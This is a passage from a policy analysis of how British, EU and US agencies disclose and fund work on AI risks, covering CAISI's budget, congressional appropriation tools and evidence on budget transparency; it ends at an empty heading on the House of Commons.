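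The assessments are mostly private. The Commission asked for new tests that only it would hold, presumably because developers who had seen the questions could train their models to pass. The contractors' briefings also go to the Commission. The public can find out who does the work, because the winning bidders announce it. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the CBRN lot with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. FAR.AI will also do some of the testing for the manipulation lot.

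### The United States

The US government publishes detailed figures on CAISI's costs, but it divides them by task and type of expense instead of by risk. For 2026, Congress provided about $55 million for AI work at CAISI's parent agency, NIST, including $10 million for CAISI. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* rounds these up to $56 million and $11 million. The rest pays for NIST's other work on measuring the performance, reliability and security of AI systems, not all of which is safety work.

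For 2027, NIST asked for another $16 million for CAISI, which would bring its budget to $27 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems, and $5 million for research and published evaluations of the most advanced models. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, gives the same breakdown and, like NIST's request, doesn't divide the money by risk. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI's proposed budget at $28 million. They seem to have included an inflation adjustment of about $1 million that was for all of NIST's AI work.

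In its request, NIST cites cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats as reasons for more testing, but doesn't rank them or give a sum for any of them. It doesn't name loss of control as a threat. Its other reasons have more to do with competition. NIST wants the money to speed up American innovation, help American AI dominate foreign markets and pay for analysis of Chinese models. So part of CAISI's budget may not be AI safety spending. For example, the same staff may test a Chinese model for security flaws, which is clearly safety work, and compare its mathematics score with an American model's, which probably isn't.

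NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) outlines the testing in four groups: general abilities such as programming and mathematics, national security, Chinese models, and the security of AI agents against attack. It breaks down only the national security group by threat, into cyber, chemical and biological. CAISI coordinates other agencies in that work, so some of the cost may fall on their budgets rather than CAISI's.

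The budget request is far more detailed about staff. It lists 34 new posts by job title, grade and salary, including two senior specialists in cyber offence who would together cost $313,192 a year. No title mentions biology or chemistry, but CAISI might still work on biological weapons, because the list also has five "AI evaluations scientists" and two "physical scientists", whose titles don't show which risks they would work on. NIST also breaks down the $16 million by type of expense, including about $3.7 million for salaries, $3 million for research contracts and $1.8 million for equipment. A legislator could use these figures to look for waste, but not to judge whether CAISI was working on the right risks.

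Other lines in the same request could mislead readers looking for priorities. NIST proposed to cut its biotechnology budget by 35%, to $38 million, but this doesn't show that it was less worried about biological weapons, because the programme mostly helps companies develop and manufacture products such as medicines. In the same year, NIST cited biological threats as a reason to expand CAISI. Comparisons with earlier years are also difficult because the 2027 request sorts NIST's main research budget into seven new categories, though NIST provides a table for converting the old categories into the new ones.

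The request contains one promise that outsiders can check. With the extra money, NIST expects to publish eight reports on advanced models in 2027 instead of four, and twelve a year by 2029. ABC News has since found that CAISI had stopped publishing such reports. If that continues, NIST will miss even the lower target.

Individual contracts can reveal a little more. When SecureBio (2026) announced its work for the EU, it mentioned that CAISI had earlier hired it to develop tests for biological threats. So CAISI spends money on that risk, although its budget has no line for it. Someone could piece together part of CAISI's spending from announcements like this, but would miss most of its own staff's work.

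Dividing the money by task is defensible, since the same testing software can serve several risks. IFP, a think tank in Washington, also budgeted by task when it estimated that CAISI would need up to $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it. That estimate includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for monitoring AI and running the tests.

But the EU contract shows that a government can give figures by risk even when some costs are shared. The Commission put the software that serves several risks into a separate lot, about 12% of the total, and divided the rest among the five risks. CAISI could publish its budget the same way, with one line for shared costs and one for each threat it names.

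### Comparison

In this table, "partly" means the government has published something at that level, but only for some of its risks or spending.

| Level of disclosure | United Kingdom | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of risks | Yes: six areas, with few details on dual-use science | Yes: five risks in the 2025 contract | Partly: cyber, chemical and biological threats, as examples |
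| Reasons for choosing them | Partly: AISI's criteria, without weights | Partly: the AI Office's legal duties, but not why it chose these five | Partly: national security, mixed with economic competition |
| Ranking | No | No | No |
| Money for each risk | Partly: new programmes in the 2026 Budget, but no split of AISI's budget | Partly: one contract of about €9 million | No: CAISI's budget is by task and type of expense |
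| Underlying assessments | Partly: some test results and methods | No: the new tests are private to the Commission | Partly: some past reports on models, but CAISI has stopped publishing them |

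## The case for publishing priorities, and the objections other than secrecy

One argument for governments publishing more about their priorities comes from health care, where officials have had to explain unpopular choices for much longer.

### Giving reasons to the people who bear the risk

No health service or insurer can pay for every treatment. In the late 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked why patients should accept a refusal they disagree with. They started from the fact that reasonable people disagree about rationing, such as whether to favour the sickest patients or those whom treatment would help most, and no principle that everyone accepts settles the matter. An insurer therefore can't justify a refusal by proving it correct and can only show that it decided fairly. Daniels and Sabin called their standard for a fair decision "accountability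 for reasonableness".

The standard has four conditions. Under the publicity condition, the insurer must publish its decisions and its reasons for them. Published reasons work a little like court precedents, because an insurer that refuses one drug for weak evidence has to explain why it pays for another with evidence just as weak. Under the appeals condition, patients and doctors must be able to challenge a decision, and the insurer must be willing to change it if they bring new evidence or better arguments. The third condition is that the reasons must be ones fair-minded people would consider relevant, and the fourth is that someone must enforce the other three. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on which medicines to pay for, comes fairly close to meeting the standard, since it publishes its reasons and lets manufacturers and patient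 groups appeal.

Much of this carries over to AI safety spending. The public pays for it and bears the remaining risk, and few people can avoid the effects of a cyberattack on their local hospital. People can also reasonably disagree about how to weigh common frauds against an unlikely pandemic. AISI partly meets the publicity condition because it publishes its criteria, but it does so without weights, so nobody can hold it to those criteria in its next decision. It also gathers input on risks from governments, society and national security bodies. This consultation is weaker than an appeal because a group that gives its views has no right to a reasoned reply.

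The comparison with health care is also weakest on appeals. A patient knows which drug the insurer refused and can show how the refusal does harm. Nobody can show that they will become a victim of fraud because the government paid for work on preventing biological attacks instead. An appeals process for AI priorities would probably have to accept appeals from organisations, such as charities for fraud victims, and might turn into another round of consultation. The publicity condition avoids this problem but has one that health care lacks, because attackers can read the published reasons.

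### Neglected risks and gaps in funding

Publishing priorities might also improve them. Fraud teams at banks and managers of hospital networks will see some harms before AISI does. They can point out one that AISI has missed only if they know what it already covers and why.

Outsiders know less than AISI, so many of their corrections will probably be wrong, but reading a bad suggestion does far less harm than missing a serious risk. A bigger problem is that outsiders get the least information about the areas where mistakes could do the most damage. For example, AISI describes its work on dual-use science in one sentence, which gives an outside biologist almost nothing to correct.

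The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it publishes its agenda to draw other research bodies to the risks on its list, encourage funding for the field and find collaborators. But the agenda doesn't show them which risks most need more work. A foundation with £5 million to give can learn from it that AISI cares about manipulation, but not whether AISI has three people working on it or thirty. Without the budget or headcount for each risk, the foundation can't tell whether its money would do more good on manipulation or on fraud.

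Better information could also lead other funders to withdraw. Haus, Wehner and de Renzio (2022), in *(When) Do Open Budgets Transform Lives?*, describe a possible parallel from Indonesian road projects. Researchers who reanalysed an experiment there found that monitoring by villagers reduced missing money only where the government wasn't also sending auditors. Villagers seem to have made less effort when they knew officials were checking. A foundation might likewise stop funding work on cyberattacks once it saw that AISI was paying for it. This would be a loss only if the foundation took its money out of AI safety altogether. If it moved the money to a neglected risk, publishing priorities would have helped funders coordinate.

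The US government has a body for coordination, NIST's AI consortium, which was set up in 2024 to gather advice on measurement standards and grew to about 280 member organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. A funder outside the consortium therefore couldn't use it to find out which problems others were already working on.

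### The 2025 changes of name and remit

In 2025 Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes and changed their remits. Both had published their earlier plans, so outsiders could compare the old remits with the new ones.

Peter Kyle announced the British change in February at the Munich Security Conference, saying that AISI would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, in the letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, he said that other programmes in the department would cover those subjects. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI. Kyle also gave AISI a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told it to test models from any country, whether open or closed. He warned in the letter that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them,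 so loss of control stayed in AISI's remit despite the new name.

The criticism centred on bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for harms it had promised to tackle. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a downgrade of ethics. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, as Fortune (2025) reported.

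Readers can check Hogarth's claim against the earlier publications, which show that it is at best incomplete. In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the institute would explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme ones, and effects on society were one of its first four areas for testing. But the cut was narrower than the new name suggested, because AISI's agenda still includes manipulation and harms from the wide use of AI.

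The American change came in June, when the U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". That would favour cyberattacks over loss of control if officials thought loss of control was still speculative. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The department also gave CAISI several jobs that have more to do with competition than safety, such as comparing American AI with foreign AI and resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation, and told it to look for backdoors in adversaries' systems.

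*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) attributes part of the motive to some Republicans' belief that "AI safety" was a euphemism for left-wing social policy. They had come to see it that way because people used the term for work on misinformation and diversity as well as on weapons.

Unlike Kyle, the department did not name any work that would stop, so people argued about what the new name meant. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The department's list of tasks partly supports both readings. In Britain, critics could object to one explicit sentence about bias, and Kyle answered them specifically in his letter.

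Publication did not stop either change. The closest thing to restraint is Kyle's letter, in which he had to explain where the work on bias would go, though he might have written it even if nobody had criticized the change. In the United States, NIST later took "safety" out of the consortium's name as well, but kept a task group on bias in generative AI. In August 2026 Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), and in November CAISI still hadn't resumed. Either government might have gone further if nobody could see what it was doing, but there is no way to check that. On the available evidence, publication made the changes visible and gave legislators questions to ask.

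### Credit for preventing harm

Politicians may spend too little on prevention because nobody thanks them for a disaster that didn't happen. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this on natural disasters in the United States. They compared each county's results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending there in the three years before each election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. Their method follows each county over time, so a county that always votes Republican doesn't distort the result, and it also removes national swings.

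When disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the county's vote. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data ruled out an effect as large as relief's. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

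The study was observational, and presidents sent more relief to counties that had already supported them. The analysis adjusts for past votes, but this may not remove all of the bias. The $15 is also an average for projects the government chose to fund, so the next project might prevent less damage.

A supporter of publication could argue that voters ignored preparedness spending because they never heard about it. If a government announced which AI risks it was trying to prevent, and later showed what the work had achieved, journalists could give it credit. Healy and Malhotra couldn't test the role of the media directly, but some of their other results make this explanation less likely. Their spending figures came from public federal data. Neither unusually large projects nor projects that a president started and finished within one term won votes.

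The best predictor of whether voters rewarded relief spending was who received the money. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. AI safety spending is almost entirely for shared purposes, such as AISI's testing of models, so publishing priorities is unlikely to win many votes for prevention.

Publishing priorities might work better by exposing ministers to blame. After a serious AI-assisted attack, the opposition could show that the government had ranked that risk near the bottom, and a minister who foresaw this would have a reason to fund work on it earlier. But the minister could instead try to avoid blame by listing every risk and giving most of them token sums.

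### Lobbying and fixed priorities

A published list would show interest groups which labels attract money. This would encourage what economists call "rent-seeking", which means working to win favours from government instead of producing something useful. A security company could present its product as protection against whichever risk ranked first. Researchers whose subject was missing could campaign to add it, until the list was too long to show any priorities.

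Lobbyists, however, don't need a published list of priorities to influence officials. Kraus notes that Cédric O, a former French digital minister and a co-founder of the AI company Mistral, argued for lighter rules in the EU's AI Act. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, although CAISI's job is to test models like OpenAI's. When a government keeps its priorities private, companies that already talk to officials have an advantage.

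Publicity can also help rivals to watch each other. Haus and colleagues summarise a study of more than 3.5 million government contracts in 30 European countries. It found that public bodies which disclosed more, especially when inviting bids, awarded fewer contracts with only one bidder, which is a warning sign of corruption in a competitive market. The study wasn't an experiment and looked at contracts rather than spending priorities, but it suggests that openness can weaken private influence as well as invite it.

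Priorities might also become harder to change once a minister has announced them. Researchers build careers around them, companies hire staff, and dropping one looks like admitting a mistake. The government may then keep funding work on a risk that has become less important. In 2025, though, both governments changed published plans quickly and with few apparent consequences. Britain dropped bias less than two years after a prime minister had promised to study it. AISI also calls its agenda a "snapshot in time", which leaves room for changes. The AI Biosecurity Lab will be harder to drop, but mainly because it will have its own staff and equipment.

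Officials who expect scrutiny may make their published priorities vaguer. In Chile, audits led public bodies to use more direct contracts, which were less transparent and made violations harder for auditors to detect, according to Haus and colleagues. An AI agency that had to publish its spending on each risk could move money into a category called "several risks". Some of that money would really address several risks, but outsiders would struggle to tell how much.

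### When scrutiny makes experts conform

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) gives a less obvious reason for keeping some choices private. In Prat's model, an expert who cares only about seeming able acts for someone who can't judge the evidence directly. Prat shows that this person can benefit from seeing how the expert's decisions turn out, but can be worse off for seeing the decisions themselves.

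Prat's numerical example can be restated as a choice between AI risks. An official can fund work on either cyberattacks or biological attacks, and each is equally likely to prove the worse threat. Half of officials are able, and the official doesn't know whether they are one of them. An able official's evidence always points to cyberattacks if those will be worse, but if biological attacks will be worse, it is equally likely to point to either threat. A less able official's evidence is equally likely to point to either threat in both cases.

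In the first case, the public sees only whether the official chose correctly. A correct choice makes the official look capable, so the official follows the evidence, which gives the best chance of being right. The official then chooses correctly five times in eight.

Suppose the public also sees which risk the official funded. If people assumed that officials always followed their evidence, the following would be their estimate of the chance that this official was able.

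| Official funds work on | If cyberattacks prove worse | If biological attacks prove worse |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 67% | 50% |
| Biological attacks | 0% | 50% |

The figure is 0% because an able official never misses a year in which cyberattacks are worse. An official whose evidence points to biological attacks therefore still does better by funding work on cyberattacks, which looks just as good if biological attacks prove worse and far better if they don't. Once every official reasons this way, the evidence no longer affects the decision, which is right only half the time. The public also stops learning which officials are able, because they all make the same choice.

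This happens only when one choice is much better evidence of ability than the other. If able officials could also recognise at least three-quarters of the years in which biological attacks were worse, they would follow their evidence even with the public watching. Publication would then help the public judge the officials without making the decisions worse. So the model gives a reason to worry about publication when a risk is fashionable, meaning that people expect a clever official to choose it, but much less reason otherwise.

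Prat also finds that a government can safely reveal more about its decisions when people can easily see the consequences, because the fear of visible failure discourages conformity. This is a problem for publishing AI safety priorities, since a priority is a decision, and officials may wait years to learn whether it was right. If no biological attack happens, the work may have prevented one, or nobody may have been planning one. Prat concludes that decisions should stay private until their consequences are visible, which for some AI risks could mean indefinitely.

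Under Prat's model, an agency such as AISI does better to publish its results than its choices. AISI could report which weaknesses it found in safeguards and whether developers fixed them, so that officials would gain more from useful work than from picking a fashionable risk. The case for publishing reasons is less clear. A general reason, such as "cyberattacks are growing fast", may only be what people expect an able official to say. But an official can defend an unusual choice more easily by publishing evidence that others can check, such as measurements of how quickly AI is improving at cyber tasks. Much of the problem in Prat's model arises because the official cannot show the evidence to anyone.

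Judging officials by results can make their decisions worse when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, as Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency*. An official who wants to be proved right won't prepare for a catastrophe with a 5% chance of happening, because it probably won't happen, even though the public would be better off if the official prepared for it. Many of the worst AI risks are of this kind, so an agency also needs to publish how likely and how severe it thought each harm would be.

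### Do open budgets change spending?

Most of these arguments assume that officials behave differently when the public can see their choices. Researchers have tested similar claims on ordinary public budgets. *The Impacts of Fiscal Openness* (de Renzio and Wehner, 2017) reviewed 38 studies of what happens when governments publish budget information or let citizens take part in budgeting. Only seven were experiments or near-experiments. Most of the others looked for correlations, which are hard to interpret because a well-run government may be both more open and more careful with money.

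| What the government opened up | What researchers found | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| National budgets in 19 OECD countries | Deficits swung widely around elections where governments disclosed little | Correlation |
| Citizens' assemblies on city budgets in Brazil | Cities that held them spent more on health and education | Correlation |
| Sums sent to schools in Uganda | The share that reached schools rose from 25% to 82% in five years | Before and after, with other reforms in the same period |
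| Audits of village roads in Indonesia | Missing money fell by eight percentage points | Randomised experiment |
| Audits of local governments in Brazil | Voters were less likely to re-elect mayors after reports of corruption | Natural experiment, because the timing of audits was random |

The strongest evidence on disclosure concerns stolen or misused money. De Renzio and Wehner found that the evidence on how governments divide money between purposes came mainly from schemes that gave citizens a say, such as the Brazilian assemblies. Publishing a budget is very different from letting people vote on it, so those results don't show that AISI would move money between risks if it published figures for each one.

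The newer research has the same gap. Haus and colleagues reviewed another 32 studies, 12 of which had designs that could convincingly show cause and effect. Eleven of those 12 involved audits. In South Africa, the party of the mayor responsible for the money gained about five percentage points in local by-elections after good audits and lost about as much after bad ones, but only if the vote came soon after the national audit report. In Brazil, raising the yearly chance of an audit by 20 percentage points reduced the share of purchasing processes with signs of corruption by about 15 points, but made no difference to how satisfied people were with health services. Two organisations that promote open budgets commissioned the review, which is a reason to give more weight to the individual experiments than to its optimistic summary.

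An audit can show that a mayor stole money or broke a purchasing rule. A government that spends too much on cyber defence and too little on preventing loss of control has done neither, so an auditor may find nothing wrong and voters may have no clear failure to punish. None of the 12 studies tested whether a national agency changes how it divides its money after publishing its priorities.

Such a test could follow Haus and colleagues' suggestion to study reforms that reach different ministries at different times. A government could require some research agencies to publish spending by risk this year and others to do so in two years, and researchers could compare how much each group's spending changed in between. There are too few AI safety institutes for this, so the test would also have to include agencies that work on other dangers, such as floods and disease.

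## How legislators influence the allocation

Legislators vote on budgets, so they can influence priorities directly as well as ask agencies to publish them. The US Congress can set the amount for a single kind of risk. For CAISI, it has set only a total, which has stayed at $10 million a year while members argued over whether it should be closer to $20 million or $100 million. The House of Commons has much less control over amounts and relies on questions and committees. The European Parliament's powers fall between the two.

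### Authorization and appropriation

An authorization is a law that sets up a programme, gives it duties and may cap its funding, but provides no money. An agency can operate without one. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, no law sets out CAISI's responsibilities, yet Congress has funded it for three years running. An authorization would mainly make CAISI more stable, because an administration that wanted to close it would have to get Congress to change the law.

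Congress could authorize a separate sum for each risk. H.R. 9363, the main bill on CAISI, authorizes one sum for the whole agency, so it would affect how money is divided among risks only through the duties it gives CAISI.

An appropriation provides the money, and Congress can make the spending instructions as exact as it likes. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), the 2027 bill for the Commerce Department and several other agencies, gives the International Trade Administration $440 million and requires it to spend at least $16.4 million of that on enforcing trade duties against China. A similar clause could require CAISI to spend at least $4 million on testing for biological threats. The bill's paragraph on NIST's research provides $1 billion, reserves about $275 million for local projects, and limits spending on official receptions to $5,000, but doesn't mention CAISI.

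The same bill also controls details less conspicuously. The government's weather and ocean agency must follow the bill's procedure for moving money if it departs from the amounts in the committee's report. Congress can therefore give a table in a report legal force without copying it into the law. The NIST paragraph does this only for the local projects.

Legislators affect priorities even when they set only a total. The House bill leaves NIST $725 million for research outside local projects, $119 million less than in 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. If NIST still gave CAISI the extra $16 million it has requested, its other programmes would have to lose that amount on top of the $119 million.

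### Explanatory statements, spending plans and reports

Congress makes many of its detailed choices in explanatory statements, which committees publish alongside appropriations bills. The statement for 2026 set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. The first amount is a minimum and the second is a maximum, so under the statement NIST could have given CAISI $6 million of this money but not $12 million. A member who was worried about AI risks would probably have wanted the minimum to apply to CAISI instead.

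An explanatory statement isn't law unless the bill makes it so. Agencies usually follow it anyway, because the same committees will write their next budget. A line such as "no less than $3 million for work on loss of control" would therefore influence how money is divided among risks almost as effectively as a clause in the law.

Such a line could also go out of date quickly. Slides by Gates and Szakal show that in June 2026, NIST's next task was its budget request for the 2028 fiscal year, which starts 16 months later, in October 2027. If AI kept improving at the rate AISI measured in early 2026, the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself would become at least eight times as long in that time. So it seems safer for Congress to set a minimum for one or two risks it thinks an agency neglects, and let managers reallocate the rest of the budget.

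Committees can also order an agency to explain how it will divide its money. The 2026 act required a spending plan from NIST's director, according to Strategic Partnerships' *NIST secures boosted $1.85B budget request under appropriations agreement*. Other agencies have had more specific orders:

- The Senate's 2027 bill for the Treasury would give it 30 days to explain how each programme, project and activity supports its cybersecurity strategy, as MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reported.
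- Congress gave the Small Business Administration 180 days to list every AI, software and cybersecurity project from the previous year, according to Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package*.

An order modelled on these could require CAISI to report how much money and how many staff it devotes to each risk it works on. The order wouldn't move any money by itself, but appropriators could use the report to set a spending minimum the following year. These reports go to committees, so Congress would have to ask separately for the figures to be made public.

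### Hearings and letters

Legislators can use a hearing to get an official's view of a budget on record, though the hearing itself can't change the budget. In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored H.R. 9363, asked Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science office, whether CAISI had enough money. Kratsios said it "can certainly benefit from more resources" and explained that the government struggles to recruit people who could earn far more at a company, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. His answer didn't commit the administration to much, since the administration had already asked for an increase. The exchange also covered only CAISI's total funding, not how to divide it among risks.

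Letters have a similar weakness. CAISI had not resumed publication by November, even though Congress had asked about its halted reports. A committee can go further by issuing a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify, but the majority party generally controls that power.

Democrats will hold the majority in both houses from January 2027, and many of them have promised to investigate AI companies and the government's ties to industry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Such a panel could compare what different departments spend on the same risk. For biological threats, it might compare spending by NIST, the health department and the Pentagon, as no single subject committee oversees all three.

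Members of the minority have even fewer options. When the House Science Committee met in June 2026 to amend and vote on H.R. 9363 and several other bills, Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to offer an amendment to have NIST study how data centers' energy and water use affects nearby communities. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reported that she didn't offer it because, she said, the majority had threatened to pull the data-center bill if she did. If she hadn't said so, there might be no public sign of the proposal.

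### The argument over CAISI's budget

CAISI received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop. Transformer reports that the administration added a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps civilian agencies replace old computer systems and pay for similar projects. The loan brought CAISI's 2026 budget to about $15 million, 50% more than Congress had appropriated.

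CAISI may have to repay the entire $10 million loan, which equals a full year of its appropriation at the current level. The fund's managers have prioritized full repayment since May 2025, although they may accept less for urgent cybersecurity and IT projects, according to MeriTalk.

| Source of the figure | Amount a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriations, 2024–2026 | $10m | Congress provided it |
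| Technology Modernization Fund | About $5m for two years | Loan |
| NIST's budget request for 2027 | $27m | Proposal to Congress |
| H.R. 9363, 2027–2032 | $20m | Authorization bill, approved in committee |
| Great American AI Act, 2027–2029 | $100m | Discussion draft |

The $20 million is $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027. If appropriators treated the $20 million as a limit, a bill meant to strengthen CAISI would keep its budget below that request.

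The $100 million is proposed in a 269-page draft bill that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft would "appropriate" the money. Transformer describes it as an authorization. If so, CAISI would get nothing extra until Congress passed a separate bill to provide the money.

Later that month, Obernolte tried to put the same figure into H.R. 9363. Roll Call and FedScoop reported that he offered an amendment at the committee's meeting and then withdrew it, saying that "it is not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". But Transformer, citing two unnamed sources, reported that a procedural rule stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Under that rule, a bill could not give CAISI more than the $20 million ceiling set by the House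 Appropriations Committee.

Roll Call and FedScoop are more convincing about the meeting, since they agree and quote what Obernolte said there. But Transformer may be right about the reason. Members sometimes offer an amendment to make a point and withdraw it because they know it can't go further. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure but wanted to authorize CAISI "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill", which would make sense if a larger sum might block the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have supported the increase. With that much support, uncertainty about the exact sum seems a weak reason to give up on any increase.

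If Obernolte withdrew the amendment because nobody knew what CAISI needed, better published figures might have changed the result. If the ceiling was the obstacle, better figures would have mattered only if they led the appropriators to raise it.

Neither dispute had produced more money by late 2026. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In late November, Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer legislation, with $100 million a year for CAISI, before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027, according to the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti (2026, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*). Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to start again. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft 2027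 spending bill for the Commerce Department on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began.

### What Congress needed to know to set the sum

Obernolte was right that nobody could know the exact figure, but members could have estimated it if they had known what CAISI would have to do and what each task cost. If developers released 20 advanced models a year and testing one model for one risk cost $500,000, testing every model for cyber, biological and chemical threats would cost $30 million a year. Adding loss of control and manipulation would raise that to $50 million. These numbers are invented, but they show why it's hard to set a total without first choosing the risks.

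The cost also depends on who does the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that private assessors would have to build an industry from scratch. Because there are only about five leading developers, government testing might be faster and more independent. CAISI would need a large testing budget if the government did the testing, but would mainly need a budget for supervision if private assessors did it. Congress hadn't chosen between the two when the committee voted on H.R. 9363.

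NIST's budget request covers some of these questions, such as what new staff would cost. But it measures results only by the number of reports NIST publishes on advanced models. By that measure, the $16 million increase buys four more reports in 2027, or $4 million per report. That figure is misleading, since much of the testing might help other agencies without leading to a published report. The measure also gives a report on a model's ability to help with biological weapons the same weight as one on its skill at mathematics.

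Members also needed to know how fast CAISI could grow. In 2025, NIST committed only $38 million of the $51 million it had for all its AI work, and it had the equivalent of 67 full-time staff for 81 posts. NIST can keep unspent research money for later years, so it didn't lose the rest. Still, a sudden jump to $100 million might leave CAISI with money it couldn't spend for some time. Obernolte seems to have seen this problem, since he also offered an amendment to remove H.R. 9363's cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. He withdrew that one as well, because the right number wasn't clear either. The highest salary among the 34 posts NIST wants to add is $169,279, which may be a bigger obstacle to hiring than the cap.

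Outside groups gave appropriators little help in setting the total. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators for more money for NIST and CAISI in an April letter, but named no sum. IFP, which signed the letter, has separately estimated that CAISI needs up to $84 million, fairly close to Obernolte's $100 million. That estimate covers only the cost of the work. A member comparing CAISI with a hospital cybersecurity programme, for example, would also need to know how much harm CAISI's work would prevent.

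NIST's request contains no figure that would help with that comparison. CAISI could at least have told Congress what it would do with budgets of $20 million, $50 million and $100 million, and which risks it would leave out at each level. Members could then have judged whether those omissions were acceptable, even without a reliable estimate of the harm.

### Three bills on advanced AI

Three proposals in Congress would give the government much larger duties. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, began as part of Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, and they introduced it in the House on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. These developers would have to write safety frameworks, release transparency reports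 with new models, and report incidents, according to the LessWrong article *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill would also license private organisations to check developers' work and let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model in an emergency.

These duties would give the public more information about companies than about the government's own spending. A transparency report might show that a new model is good at finding software flaws, but not whether the Commerce Department spends more on guarding against that danger than against biological weapons.

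But the bill could improve the evidence behind those choices. Incident reports would show which kinds of failure are becoming more common, and officials now rely on expert judgment for much of that. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also treats catastrophic risk as acceptably mitigated when a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. Applying that test would require an estimate of the risk's size. If officials made such estimates for many models, Congress could ask for a summary by type of risk and compare it with the budget.

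*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with the other two proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

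Duties like these would steer money whether or not Congress mentioned any particular risk. A regulator that has to approve every advanced model before release must fund that work first, so when money is short it could delay research on problems that may be several years away. If the MONITOR Act passed without a large budget, testing for dangers that are already easy to measure, such as cyberattacks, could crowd out research on loss of control. A small budget could also weaken the approvals themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a testing requirement is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

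None of the three was law on 4 December 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found support in both parties for rules on advanced models but called their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. President Trump, whose veto would block a bill unless Congress overrode it, has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

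### The House of Commons

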